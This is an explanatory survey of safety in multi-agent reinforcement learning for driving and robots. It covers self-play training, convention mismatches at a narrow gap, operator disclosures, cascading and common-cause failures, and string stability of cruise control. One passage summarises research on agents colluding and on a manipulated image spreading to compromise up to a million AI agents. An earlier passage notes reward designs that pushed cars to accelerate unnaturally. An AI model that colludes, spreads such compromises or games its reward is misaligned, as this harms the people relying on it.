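# Safety of multi-agent reinforcement learning in driving and robotics: attacks, unfamiliar conditions and cascading failures

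## How several machines learn to act together, and where such policies are in use

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training two or more machines by trial and error in a shared environment, where each machine's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers use it to train simulated cars, teams of robots and groups of drones. Unlike a machine working alone, a machine in a group can fail because of something its neighbours did, and its failure can in turn disrupt them.

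Most published failures of policies that learned together come from simulators. The large failures on real roads involved commercial fleets, and there is no public evidence that their operators trained the cars together. Judging whether a lesson from simulation applies to real roads therefore requires knowing how the machines in each case learned to act.

### One learner, then two

In its basic form, reinforcement learning trains a single agent, meaning a machine and the software that controls it. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and earns a reward, a number its designers chose to score the result. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training runs the agent through a very large number of attempts and adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

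In *SPACER*, for example, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars at Applied Intuition, a company that makes software for autonomous vehicles. Each car observes the vehicles, lanes and road features within 50 metres and chooses a short movement five times a second. It gains reward for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and another 0.75 for leaving the road. These rewards only approximate good driving. Some earlier simulators rewarded a car on arrival and then removed it from the scene. Chang and colleagues point out that this gave cars an incentive to accelerate unnaturally towards the goal.

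When only one machine is learning, the same action in the same situation has the same spread of results throughout training. This is no longer true when a second machine is learning too. Suppose one car learns that nosing into a merge works because the car behind always brakes. The car behind is also learning, and may discover that it loses time by braking. Once it stops braking, the same move ends in a collision, although the road, the cars and the physics haven't changed.

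### The Markov game

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the Markov game. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version for a fully cooperative team. It has these parts:

- agents numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, where a state s describes the whole scene;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice by everybody makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
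- a transition rule p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agents take joint action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a), which the whole team shares;
- a probability for each starting state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the transition rule: the next state depends on the present state and the joint action, and on nothing earlier. Agent i does not see all of s. It gets a local view sᵢ and draws its action from its own policy πᵢ. Together the policies form a joint policy π, and training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

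J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Ordinary traffic fits a more general form, in which each agent has its own reward. Drivers want to reach different places, and one driver's trip doesn't count towards another's reward.

The constrained Markov game adds a safety cost Cᵢ(s, a) for each agent, which is never negative, and a threshold cᵢ. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot comes too close to another and 0 otherwise. The team still maximises reward, but now every agent's expected cost has to stay within its limit:

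J_Cᵢ(π) = E[ Cᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γCᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Cᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ cᵢ

Cost is kept separate from reward because other rewards can outweigh a penalty inside the reward. If a collision subtracts 10 points and a quick trip adds 1, a policy that crashes once in every hundred quick trips still scores 90. A separate limit on cost prevents quick trips from offsetting collisions in this way, but it has two weaknesses that matter for fleets. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it overall and still far exceed it on an occasional day. It also applies to the joint policy π, so replacing one member of the team changes π, and the earlier calculation no longer guarantees that the limit is met.

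The same notation gives the trouble with a second learner an exact form. What agent i experiences is the transition rule averaged over whatever the others are likely to do:

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of every agent except i, π₋ᵢ gives the probability of those actions under the other agents' policies, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The physics, p, stays fixed during training, but the other agents' policies change, so pᵢ drifts and agent i's earlier experience no longer matches the environment it faces. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

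### Training together, acting apart

One widely used remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a foundation of the field. During training, a second network called the critic receives far more information than any single agent, often the full state and every agent's actions, and estimates how much reward will follow. An agent that learns from these estimates can distinguish the bad results of its own actions from those of its neighbours' actions. This also helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent erred, and when, from a reward the whole team shares.

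The critic is used only during training. Once deployed, each machine runs its own policy on its own local observations, so it needs no link to a central computer and can keep operating if its radio fails. But each policy still depends on how its partners behaved in training. For example, the northbound robot moves first because the southbound robot always waited in training. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing on board confirms that the oncoming robot is the one it trained with.

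Self-play is another way to supply the other agents. The learner practises against copies of itself or against earlier versions. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *TerraZero* that nobody has to design a curriculum, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy and the encounters get harder. Well-known programs for Go and the video game Dota used the same principle. In TerraZero, also from Applied Intuition, one policy controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and it learns without any examples of human driving.

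All this happens in simulators because learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Killian, Bowers and colleagues (2025) trained a driver on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, Gigaflow, simulated 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-processor machine.

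Engineers can combine the two methods. Chang and colleagues trained up to 64 cars at a time by self-play, all with the same small network and each acting on its own local view. They also used a reference model, which had learned from recordings of human drivers and could see the whole scene. At every step, each car's reward included a term proportional to log π_ref(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave to the car's action. The model gives a probability near zero to a move that human drivers would hardly ever make, so the logarithm is a large negative number and the car's reward falls. The reference model is not used after training.

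A driving policy trained only with copies of itself may learn habits that work well with those copies but fail with other drivers.

### Two cars at a narrow gap

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A northbound car and a southbound car arrive where a lane narrows until only one car fits. Each can go or wait, and both receive the same reward.

| | Southbound goes | Southbound waits |
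|---|---|---|
| Northbound goes | −10 (collision) | 1 (northbound passes first) |
| Northbound waits | 1 (southbound passes first) | 0 (neither moves) |

Two cells in the table have a reward of 1, and nothing in the table favors either one. Let q be the probability that the southbound car goes. The northbound car's average reward is −10q + (1 − q) = 1 − 11q if it goes and q if it waits. Going is better only if 1 − 11q is more than q, that is, if q is below one twelfth.

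Early in training both cars act at random, so q is one half. Going then averages −4.5 and waiting 0.5, so both cars learn to wait. As they do, each changes the problem the other faces. Once the southbound car goes less than one time in twelve, going becomes the better choice for the northbound car, and the same holds with the cars swapped. Around that point, whichever car by chance goes slightly more often makes waiting better for the other, and the difference grows until the pair settles into a convention. Pair A might settle on "northbound first" and pair B, trained with different random numbers, on "southbound first". Each pair gets the full reward of 1 at every meeting and never crashes.

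When A's northbound car meets B's southbound car, both go and they collide. When B's northbound car meets A's southbound car, both wait and neither ever gets through. All four cars are doing what earned them the highest reward in training. If half the cars on a road came from each training run and met at random, a quarter of the meetings would end in a collision and another quarter in a standstill, and the average reward would drop from 1 to −2.

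A safety constraint would not have caught this. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is one collision in a hundred meetings, both pairs pass with a cost of zero. The first mixed pair has a cost of 1 at every meeting, but nobody trained that joint policy, so nobody checked it against the limit.

Unlike these two cars, real cars can detect whether the other car is slowing down and revise their choice. A policy learns to use such cues if it has trained with partners that behave in different ways, so Wu and colleagues vary the size, handling and reward weights of their simulated road users from one episode to the next. They also add vehicles that follow fixed rules and pedestrians who jaywalk. Chang and colleagues use a reference model to pull the policy towards conventions that people already hold.

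### Three kinds of system

The example also suggests sorting the machines now in use or in development according to who they trained with and who they meet afterwards.

A jointly trained team consists of agents that learned together and are deployed together, such as robots that share a warehouse floor. Their conventions match because they formed them with one another. The team is at risk when one member stops behaving as it did in training, whether because of a fault, a software update or false sensor readings. It is hard to say how many such teams operate outside laboratories. Zhu and colleagues write that multi-agent reinforcement learning is "increasingly deployed" in real systems, and mention robot and drone swarms, power grids and traffic signals. However, this is a remark in their introduction, and their own experiments ran on benchmarks.

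A driving policy trained by self-play practises with copies of itself, but when it is used among people, most of the road users it meets learned to drive in some other way. The gap problem applies to it directly, with human drivers in place of pair B. If the maker sells enough vehicles that use the policy, its copies will also meet each other, under the conditions they trained for.

The third kind is a driving system developed for one vehicle and installed in many. Its engineers may have trained it to imitate people, written some of its rules by hand, or used reinforcement learning among vehicles that do not learn. None of these methods teaches the system to coordinate with copies of itself, yet a large fleet puts those copies on the same streets every day, all with the same flaws. An experiment that ran 100 cars with learned speed control on an American highway also belongs here, because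 the researchers had trained the controller as a single agent.

Two robotaxis that give way to each other smoothly may have been trained together, or each may respond to the other as it would to any unfamiliar, careful driver. Observers cannot tell which is true from the cars' behaviour alone. They would need to know how the developer trained the cars, and developers disclose only part of this.

### What operators have disclosed

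Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has come closest to describing self-play as part of a commercial product. Its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) presents a "self-play-based framework" for driving policy called Artificial Community Intelligence. The framework puts simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts and simulates what the sensors would report, without rendering realistic images. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) adds from that month's earnings call that the framework is built on multi-agent reinforcement learning, and that Shashua, the chief executive, spoke of reaching a billion training hours overnight.

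Mobileye (2018) had already described a test fleet in which one system, trained by reinforcement learning, proposed driving actions and a second system approved or rejected them.

It is less clear whether any car on the road today uses a policy from the new framework. Shashua told investors that the idea had been "fully productized", while Schwiger describes a layer that the company is still developing. This matters because MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility company, aims to have more than 100,000 vehicles running on Mobileye's system by 2033. Mobileye reports that plan on the same page as the self-play framework but does not connect the two.

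PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, uses self-play more indirectly. According to its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its truck driver, SuperDrive, is based on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. The company separately trains simulated drivers by letting them interact, then uses them as traffic, and SuperDrive learns from the resulting merges, cut-ins and near misses. Engineers can deliberately make the traffic more difficult, for example by having 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same moment. PlusAI also writes on the same page that SuperDrive updates its own policy after each round of simulation, which suggests that it takes part in self-play directly and does not quite fit the first description. Either way, the finished truck will drive among people, and a separate layer checks each path the learned planner proposes before the truck commits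 to it.

The most recent case is Baidu, a Chinese technology company whose robotaxi service, Apollo Go, operates in 28 cities and has completed more than 23 million rides, according to *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026). On 3 November 2026, Baidu presented Apollo World, a world model, which is a learned simulator that predicts from moment to moment how a scene will develop. It generates the camera images and laser-scanner readings that a car would receive, and the driving software's response affects what happens next in the simulation.

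The other cars and pedestrians in the Apollo World simulator are AI agents with their own goals, not scripted behavior. The fullest description is 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), from a Chinese outlet that covers artificial intelligence. A car beside the robotaxi can merge if the robotaxi takes the elevated road, or may stop and wait if it stays on the surface street. Engineers can make the surrounding drivers more aggressive or more timid. Older simulators that replay recorded traffic cannot do any of this, because a recorded car follows its old path even when the car under test brakes in front of it.

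So Baidu's driving software meets simulated agents that react to it. Whether this amounts to multi-agent reinforcement learning depends on two facts. The first is whether the software learns in Apollo World or is only tested there. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports Baidu's statement that Apollo World is already used to train the fleet. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, instead describes testing and validation, and quotes Baidu's chief driving architect, Liang Wang, who called a world model "an examiner of autonomous-driving safety". Sia also describes testing, but adds that the results feed back into the development of the vehicles, which could mean anything from engineers reading failure reports to fully automatic training.

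Lucia, Sia and Reuters also do not report how the simulated road users learned to behave. If Baidu trained them beforehand on recordings of traffic and then froze them, they react to its driver, but their policies do not change while it learns. If they are copies of the driver and improve along with it, Apollo World is self-play. 机器之心 also mentions a virtual fleet, in which several simulated robotaxis carry out different trips in parallel. These cars might share streets and get in each other's way, or they might drive in separate simulations. Based on what Baidu has made public, Apollo Go looks most like the third kind of system, one driver in many cars, with unusually responsive traffic to practise on.

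Baidu says the Apollo World simulator can cover up to 100,000 kilometres a day. Lucia reports that each new version of the driving model needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average, a distance the simulator could cover in about a week.

Tesla also appears to belong with the third kind. Reuters reports that the company wants to put a single neural network, trained on video of human driving, into a growing fleet of its Cybercab robotaxis. The report describes the system in only one sentence, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning also plays some part.

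Several companies have published self-play research without tying it to a product. Applied Intuition reports TerraZero's results on simulation benchmarks. Valeo, a French maker of car parts, worked with New York University and the research group KE:SAI on an open-source training framework and a set of pre-trained drivers, which Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues make publicly available in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes deployment on a real road in the Estonian city of Tartu as a longer-term goal.

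None of the accounts from Mobileye, PlusAI, Baidu and Tesla describes a fleet whose vehicles were trained together to act as a team. The accounts don't show whether Waymo, WeRide or Pony.ai, which also run robotaxis, train their vehicles this way, or whether operators of warehouse robots and drones do. Joint training would be a more natural choice for warehouse robots and drones, because a single owner controls every machine in the space.

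## What counts as a cascading failure

Ten robotaxis could stop on the same street within 15 minutes for any of several reasons, whether or not they were trained together. The first car may have blocked the other nine, all ten may have lost the same mobile network, or each may have asked remote staff for help while too many other cars were doing the same. Passengers would notice little difference, but a measure that prevents one of these events may not prevent the others.

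In a cascading failure, one machine's failure causes others to fail, which may cause more failures. The later failures would not have happened without the first. If the nine cars would have driven on had the first car not failed, the event was a cascade. In a common-cause failure, many machines fail together because they share a fault, a service or a blind spot. For example, cars that lost their network would have stopped whatever the first car did. In an overload, a shared resource, such as remote staff or road space, fails because too many machines need it at once.

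Overload and common cause are easy to confuse, so it also helps to ask how a machine would have performed alone under the same conditions.

| | If the first machine had not failed | If one machine had met the same conditions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | The later failures do not happen | It keeps working |
| Common-cause failure | The others fail anyway | It fails |
| Overload | Nearly all the others still fail | It gets what it needs and keeps working |

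Car engineers already use part of this scheme. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the industry's main standard for electronic safety, defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element that results from a root cause and then makes another element fail. A common-cause failure results "directly from a single specific event or root cause", and ISO adds that such failures are not cascading. The standard covers electronics in road vehicles, so its elements are parts such as a sensor or a brake controller. The 2011 edition, quoted in Haworth's *A question about ISO26262* (2017), limited a cascade to elements of the same "item", roughly the equipment behind one vehicle function. The 2018 edition allows a cascade to spread to a different item. Treating whole cars and robots as elements stretches the definition further, but the causal structure stays the same.

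Statistics alone cannot show whether one failure caused another or both had a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that two items are dependent when the failure of one changes the probability that the other has failed. This applies both to a car blocked by its neighbour and to two cars with the same software fault. In a simulator, researchers can remove the first failure and run the scene again, but after an incident on a real road, investigators have to work out from the logs what would have happened without that failure.

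### How far a cascade spreads

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

Suppose, hypothetically, that each robot that stalls in a warehouse aisle causes an average of 0.5 others to stall, so R is 0.5. The expected total is then 2 stalled robots, including the first. If more crowded aisles raise R to 0.9, the expected total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A small increase in R therefore adds far more stalled robots when R is near 1 than when it is low.

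Incidents vary widely in size around the average. If the number of robots that each stall strands follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of chance events, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of incidents end with the first robot. The standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average, largely because a few incidents are very large. A manager who has reviewed a couple of dozen stalls may well have seen none of these, and would then underestimate how far a stall can spread.

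When R is above 1, the formula no longer applies. At R = 1.2, about 69% of incidents still die out on their own. The other 31% grow until no robots are left to strand or something else stops them.

This model is a branching process, and its best-developed use in engineering is for blackouts. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) showed how to estimate R from records of past failures. In an invented example, three incidents involve seven failures. Three of the failures started the incidents and earlier failures caused the other four, so the estimate of R is 4/7, or about 0.57. This shortcut works only for incidents that died out on their own. Dobson and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated blackouts for each case. In a standard test network at ordinary loads, the estimate predicted the distribution of blackout sizes very well.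 It did worse where many blackouts hit some limit and stopped growing.

Estimating R is attractive for fleets because large incidents are rare. According to Dobson and colleagues, when R is near 1, measuring the frequency of large blackouts directly takes 1,000 to 10,000 blackouts, whereas 20 are enough to estimate R with a standard deviation of no more than about 0.13. That is still too coarse to distinguish an R of 0.9 from one slightly above 1, the distinction an operator would most want to make. Estimating R also requires sorting the failures into generations, which Ren and Dobson did with nine years of real outages on a grid of about 200 lines. To do the same, a robotaxi operator would need logs that show which car blocked which.

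A constant R is a simplification. According to Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, the characteristic feature of a cascade is that failures weaken the system and make further failures more likely.

In a fleet, R would rise as stopped cars filled the streets. R may also depend on how the robots were trained. Robots that learned as a team may never have practised with a partner that stands still, so one robot's stall could leave the others with no good action. Power lines do not learn, so studying blackouts cannot show how large this effect is.

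### One cause, many machines

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 for equipment with backups. It splits the rate λ at which a component fails into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers independent failures of a single component. The second covers common-cause failures, in which one cause affects every component at once, so β is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause.

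Suppose, with invented figures, that ten robotaxis in one district each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten stop in the same hour is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively zero. Now suppose that β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, is 1%. A shared cause then stops all ten with a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 an hour, or 1 in 100,000, which is about once in 11 years of continuous service. If β is 10%, it happens about every 14 months. Doubling the number of cars lowers the independent estimate to 10⁻⁶⁰ but does not change the common-cause figure.

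An analyst who measures each car's failure rate perfectly can still be off by a factor of 10²⁵ if they multiply the rates together.

Rausand and Lundteigen report that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, leads to values of β between 0.5% and 5% for units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out an action. These ranges may not apply well to fleets, because they describe backup components, which engineers can deliberately separate and build differently, whereas an operator may want every car to run the same software.

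The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but a bad map of one district would stop only the cars there. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call this model the de facto choice for safety systems since IEC 61508. According to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use the Alpha Factor or Multiple Greek Letter models instead. These give separate probabilities to events that disable two components, three components and so on, which would suit a fleet better if the data to estimate those probabilities were available.

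Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common property that exposes several items to the root cause. When cars with identical software all misjudge an unusual junction, the junction's layout is part of the root cause and the software is the coupling factor. Rebuilding the junction or running different software in some of the cars would help.

### Too many requests at once

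Many driverless fleets rely on remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path. In another invented example, these staff can handle 60 requests a minute and normally receive 30. Then the traffic lights fail across a city, and requests rise to 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. A car that asks for help at that point waits 1,200 / 60 = 20 minutes. Even if requests then drop back to 30 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes.

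No single car caused this, because removing one request would shorten the wait for everyone behind it by only one second. No car needs to be faulty either, since each would have continued if it had received a prompt answer.

Overload is also easy to miss in a pilot. Under the same conditions, a fleet half the size would send 50 requests a minute, which is within the capacity of 60, so no lasting queue would form. The operator could double the fleet after a faultless trial and not discover the problem until the lights fail.

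### How the three combine

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stopped car traps another car every ten minutes on average until staff get it moving. If staff take five minutes, R is 0.5. A faulty map update then stops 20 cars at once, which is a common-cause failure. Each of the 20 starts its own chain, so the expected total is 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 stopped cars. But those cars all request help, and if the extra requests lengthen the wait to nine minutes, R rises to 0.9 and the expected total to 200. If the wait exceeds ten minutes, R exceeds 1, and an update that directly stopped 20 cars could end up stopping most of a fleet.

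Overload can also link one failure to the next. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload them. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes models in which failures spread through overload and others in which an element fails because it depends on a failed one. Both kinds behave as branching processes with the same critical point, at which each failure causes one further failure on average.

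A cascade can in turn produce a common cause, as ISO notes. For example, a warehouse robot's faulty radio could flood the wireless network and disconnect every other robot. The robot's failure causes the network's failure, which is a cascade, and the network's failure is then the common cause of the other robots' lost connections. It therefore makes more sense to classify each step of a real event, such as the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, than to give the whole event one label.

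### Four hard cases

In a pile-up, one car crashes in fog, a second hits it and a third hits the second. If the second car would have driven on safely without the first wreck in its way, its crash is part of a cascade, even though the fog affected all three cars. In that case, the fog raised R by shortening the distance at which drivers could see a wreck. If all three had slid off the same icy bend separately, the ice would be a common cause. The test is harder to apply when a car would have hit either of two wrecks, because removing just one changes nothing. Investigators then have to consider what would have happened without both. Braking before the crash is a separate matter of string stability, the property that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along a line of vehicles.

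**When two robots block each other indefinitely**, each waits because the other is waiting, so removing either one frees the other. Neither failure came first, so it is better to treat the standstill as a single failure of the pair, like the failure of the two cars that had learned different conventions and met at the narrow gap. A cascade begins if a third robot gets stuck behind them.

When identical cars misread the same sign, that is a common-cause failure, even if they pass the sign an hour apart and the error seems to spread from one to the next. ISO would also call it a common-mode failure, because the cars fail in the same manner. In ISO's example, two temperature sensors check each other, but if both drift in the same way, their readings still agree and the check finds nothing. Two cars that compare their readings of the sign have the same problem. If the first car uploads its mistake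 to a shared map and later cars rely on the map instead of their cameras, the error does spread, because without it the later cars would have read the sign for themselves.

**A stalled car that delays an ambulance** clearly passes the causal test, since the ambulance would otherwise have arrived on time, but no second machine fails. "Escalating" is a more fitting term, taken from studies of infrastructure. In Peerenboom's scheme, as described in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), a failure is escalating when one disruption worsens another that arose independently. Here the patient was already ill, and the stalled car made the emergency worse. The delay may be the incident's most serious harm, but it should not count towards R, which measures how many more machines will stop.

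### Risk taxonomies and the case for a broader definition

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by other criteria, starting with the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and in collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The narrow gap is a case of miscoordination. The paper also lists seven risk factors that apply across these failures. One of them, network effects, has separate entries for the spread of errors (cascades) and the correlated failures of similar agents (common-cause failures).

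Hammond and colleagues' evidence on spreading errors comes from language models. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. Growth that fast implies an R well above 1. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. But these agents pass content to one another and act on it, whereas a car gets most of its information about another car by observing its movement, so the result is weak evidence about R on a road.

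Some definitions are much broader than the causal test between machines. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, a page from the German research organisation, quotes Pescaroli and Alexander (2015), who define cascades as linked sequences of events that end in "physical, social or economic disruption". The page also gives an official German definition, which requires each event to cause the next and all of them to trace back to one initial event. An even broader definition would count any system-wide loss as a cascade, whatever caused it.

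There is a decent case for a broad definition. A city with 50 blocked junctions has the same problem whether the cars stopped one another or lost a shared service. Outsiders can count stopped cars, but they rarely have the logs needed to establish why the cars stopped, and an operator that controls the logs could dispute the cause to avoid an embarrassing label. A broad definition would also include the delayed ambulance.

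If the definition of a cascade includes failures with a shared cause, the number of failed agents no longer indicates which remedy would work. Suppose a network outage stops 50 cars and an analyst treats the event as a cascade from a single car. Setting 1 / (1 − R) equal to 50, where R is the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, gives R = 0.98. This suggests a fleet close to runaway failure and might lead the operator to space its cars further apart. But the true R could be zero. The extra spacing would then achieve nothing, whereas a second network provider might have prevented the event. Analysts using the broad definition could also mistake a mass stop on real roads for confirmation of simulations in which failures spread between jointly trained agents, even if no failure had spread between the cars.

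Operators and regulators can avoid most of this by calling the outcome a mass stop and recording its causes separately. They can count the stopped cars within hours, but they can't identify the causes until someone has gone through the logs.

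## Disturbances that grow from one vehicle to the next

On a busy motorway, one driver slows briefly, the driver behind brakes slightly harder, and the next harder still, until a car further back stops completely. The stoppage then travels backwards through the traffic as a stop-and-go wave, and drivers who reach it minutes later see nothing on the road to explain it. Engineers understand this better than any other way disturbances spread between vehicles, because they can reproduce it on a test track and predict it with simple algebra.

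A wave can start without an accident or a narrowing of the road. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 cars drive round a closed loop. The traffic flowed evenly at first, but small fluctuations in the drivers' speed turned it into a jam.

### The gain from one car to the next

The gain g is the size of a follower's change in speed divided by the size of its leader's. If the first car slows by d, the nth follower slows by d × gⁿ. For example, if the first car slows by 2 m/s and the gain is 1.05, the 25th follower slows by 2 × 1.05²⁵, or about 6.8 m/s. At a gain of 0.95, it slows by only about 0.55 m/s. A line of vehicles with a gain below 1 is string-stable.

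The critical value of the gain is 1, as it is for R in a cascade. R counts the further failures that each failure causes, while the gain measures how much a disturbance's size changes from one car to the next. A disturbance can grow through a long line of cars that are all working normally, and it causes a failure only when it exceeds what some car can handle.

A car's gain also depends on how quickly the speed ahead rises and falls. For small disturbances, Korbmacher and colleagues describe a follower by three numbers:

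change in acceleration = a × (change in gap) + b × (change in own speed) + c × (change in leader's speed)

Here a is positive, because a driver speeds up when the gap widens, and b is negative, because a driver already going too fast slows down. If the leader's speed ripples with angular frequency ω, the gain is given by

g(ω)² = (a² + c²ω²) / ((a − ω²)² + b²ω²)

This stays at or below 1 for every ω only if b² − c² ≥ 2a, which is the condition for string stability. A driver who reacts strongly to the gap but weakly to speed has a large a and a small b, and tends not to meet this condition. The gap changes only after the two speeds have differed for a while, so the driver brakes late and then has to brake harder.

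This condition is stricter than the one for a single car. Any follower with a positive a and a negative b eventually settles at the right distance behind a leader moving at constant speed. A car can therefore pass a test for settling and still amplify waves.

### Simulating human drivers

Many traffic simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model for people. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the closing speed Δv:

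dv/dt = A × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

The first two terms in the brackets make the car accelerate towards its desired speed v₀. The third slows it down when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in on the car ahead. A is the maximum acceleration and B is a comfortable rate of braking.

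In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) set v₀ to 35 m/s, T to 1.24 seconds, A to 1.3 m/s², B to 2 m/s² and s₀ to 2 metres. They chose string-unstable values so that their simulated drivers would pass waves on. At 10 m/s, these values give b² − c² ≈ 0.30 and 2a ≈ 0.36, so the condition narrowly fails. The gain peaks at about 1.01, and 24 such drivers in a row would enlarge a small dip by about a quarter. At 20 m/s, the two sides of the condition are almost equal, so these drivers amplify waves mainly in slow traffic.

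### Cruise control on test tracks and public roads

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down when the car ahead is slower. Early simulations suggested that it would smooth traffic flow, and some found that equipping a fifth of the cars could nearly eliminate congestion. Tests of commercial systems have been much less encouraging.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from the 2018 model year, from two makes, over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a planned series of speed changes. The makers do not publish their control software, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

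acceleration = k₁ × (s − η − hv) + k₂ × (leader's speed − v)

Here η is the gap at a standstill, h is the time gap, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to errors in distance and speed. If the car's sensors have no delay, the stability condition becomes k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2. With the values fitted to the seven cars, each at its shortest and longest following setting, the left side is between about 0.3 and 0.9, well below the required 2.

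Delay makes disturbances grow more. For one of the sedans at its shortest setting, the fitted values imply a peak gain of about 1.13 without delay and about 1.28 with the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds. The higher peak occurs for waves that last around 35 seconds.

Gunter and colleagues then checked the result on a track with seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more than the car in front, and by the seventh the drop in speed had reached 25 mph, growing by a factor of about 1.23 per car on average. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted that this car would slow only to about 33 mph.

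The six cars ahead of it were all working as designed. An engineer looking only for the first faulty car would not find one.

Korbmacher and colleagues report that later tests gave similar results. Five cars from four manufacturers, tested in Sweden, took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead and showed clear signs of instability. So did ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground. In 2019, Knoop and colleagues drove seven equipped cars almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision.

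A longer following distance helps, but studies disagree on how much. In the OpenACC database, a collection of such experiments, long time gaps are associated with stability. But every car that Gunter and colleagues tested was unstable even at its longest setting, although most amplified waves more slowly there. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a 2015 electric car's unstable system could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

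Human drivers also amplify waves, and it is less clear whether these systems are worse. Gunter and colleagues left that question open. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems often do worse than human drivers because makers favour a smooth ride over a quick response.

In the research, radio links between cars are the most reliable way to reduce the growth of disturbances along a line of cars. Milanés and Shladover tested four cars with and without such links in 2014. Ordinary cruise control was string-unstable, meaning that disturbances grew from one car to the next, while the connected version was stable. A connected car can begin braking when the car ahead does, before the gap between them has changed.

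### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

If most drivers amplify waves, a few cars could be controlled to absorb them. In 2018, Stern and colleagues had one controlled car drive among human drivers on a closed loop. Jang and colleagues report that the controlled car cut the variation in speed by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%.

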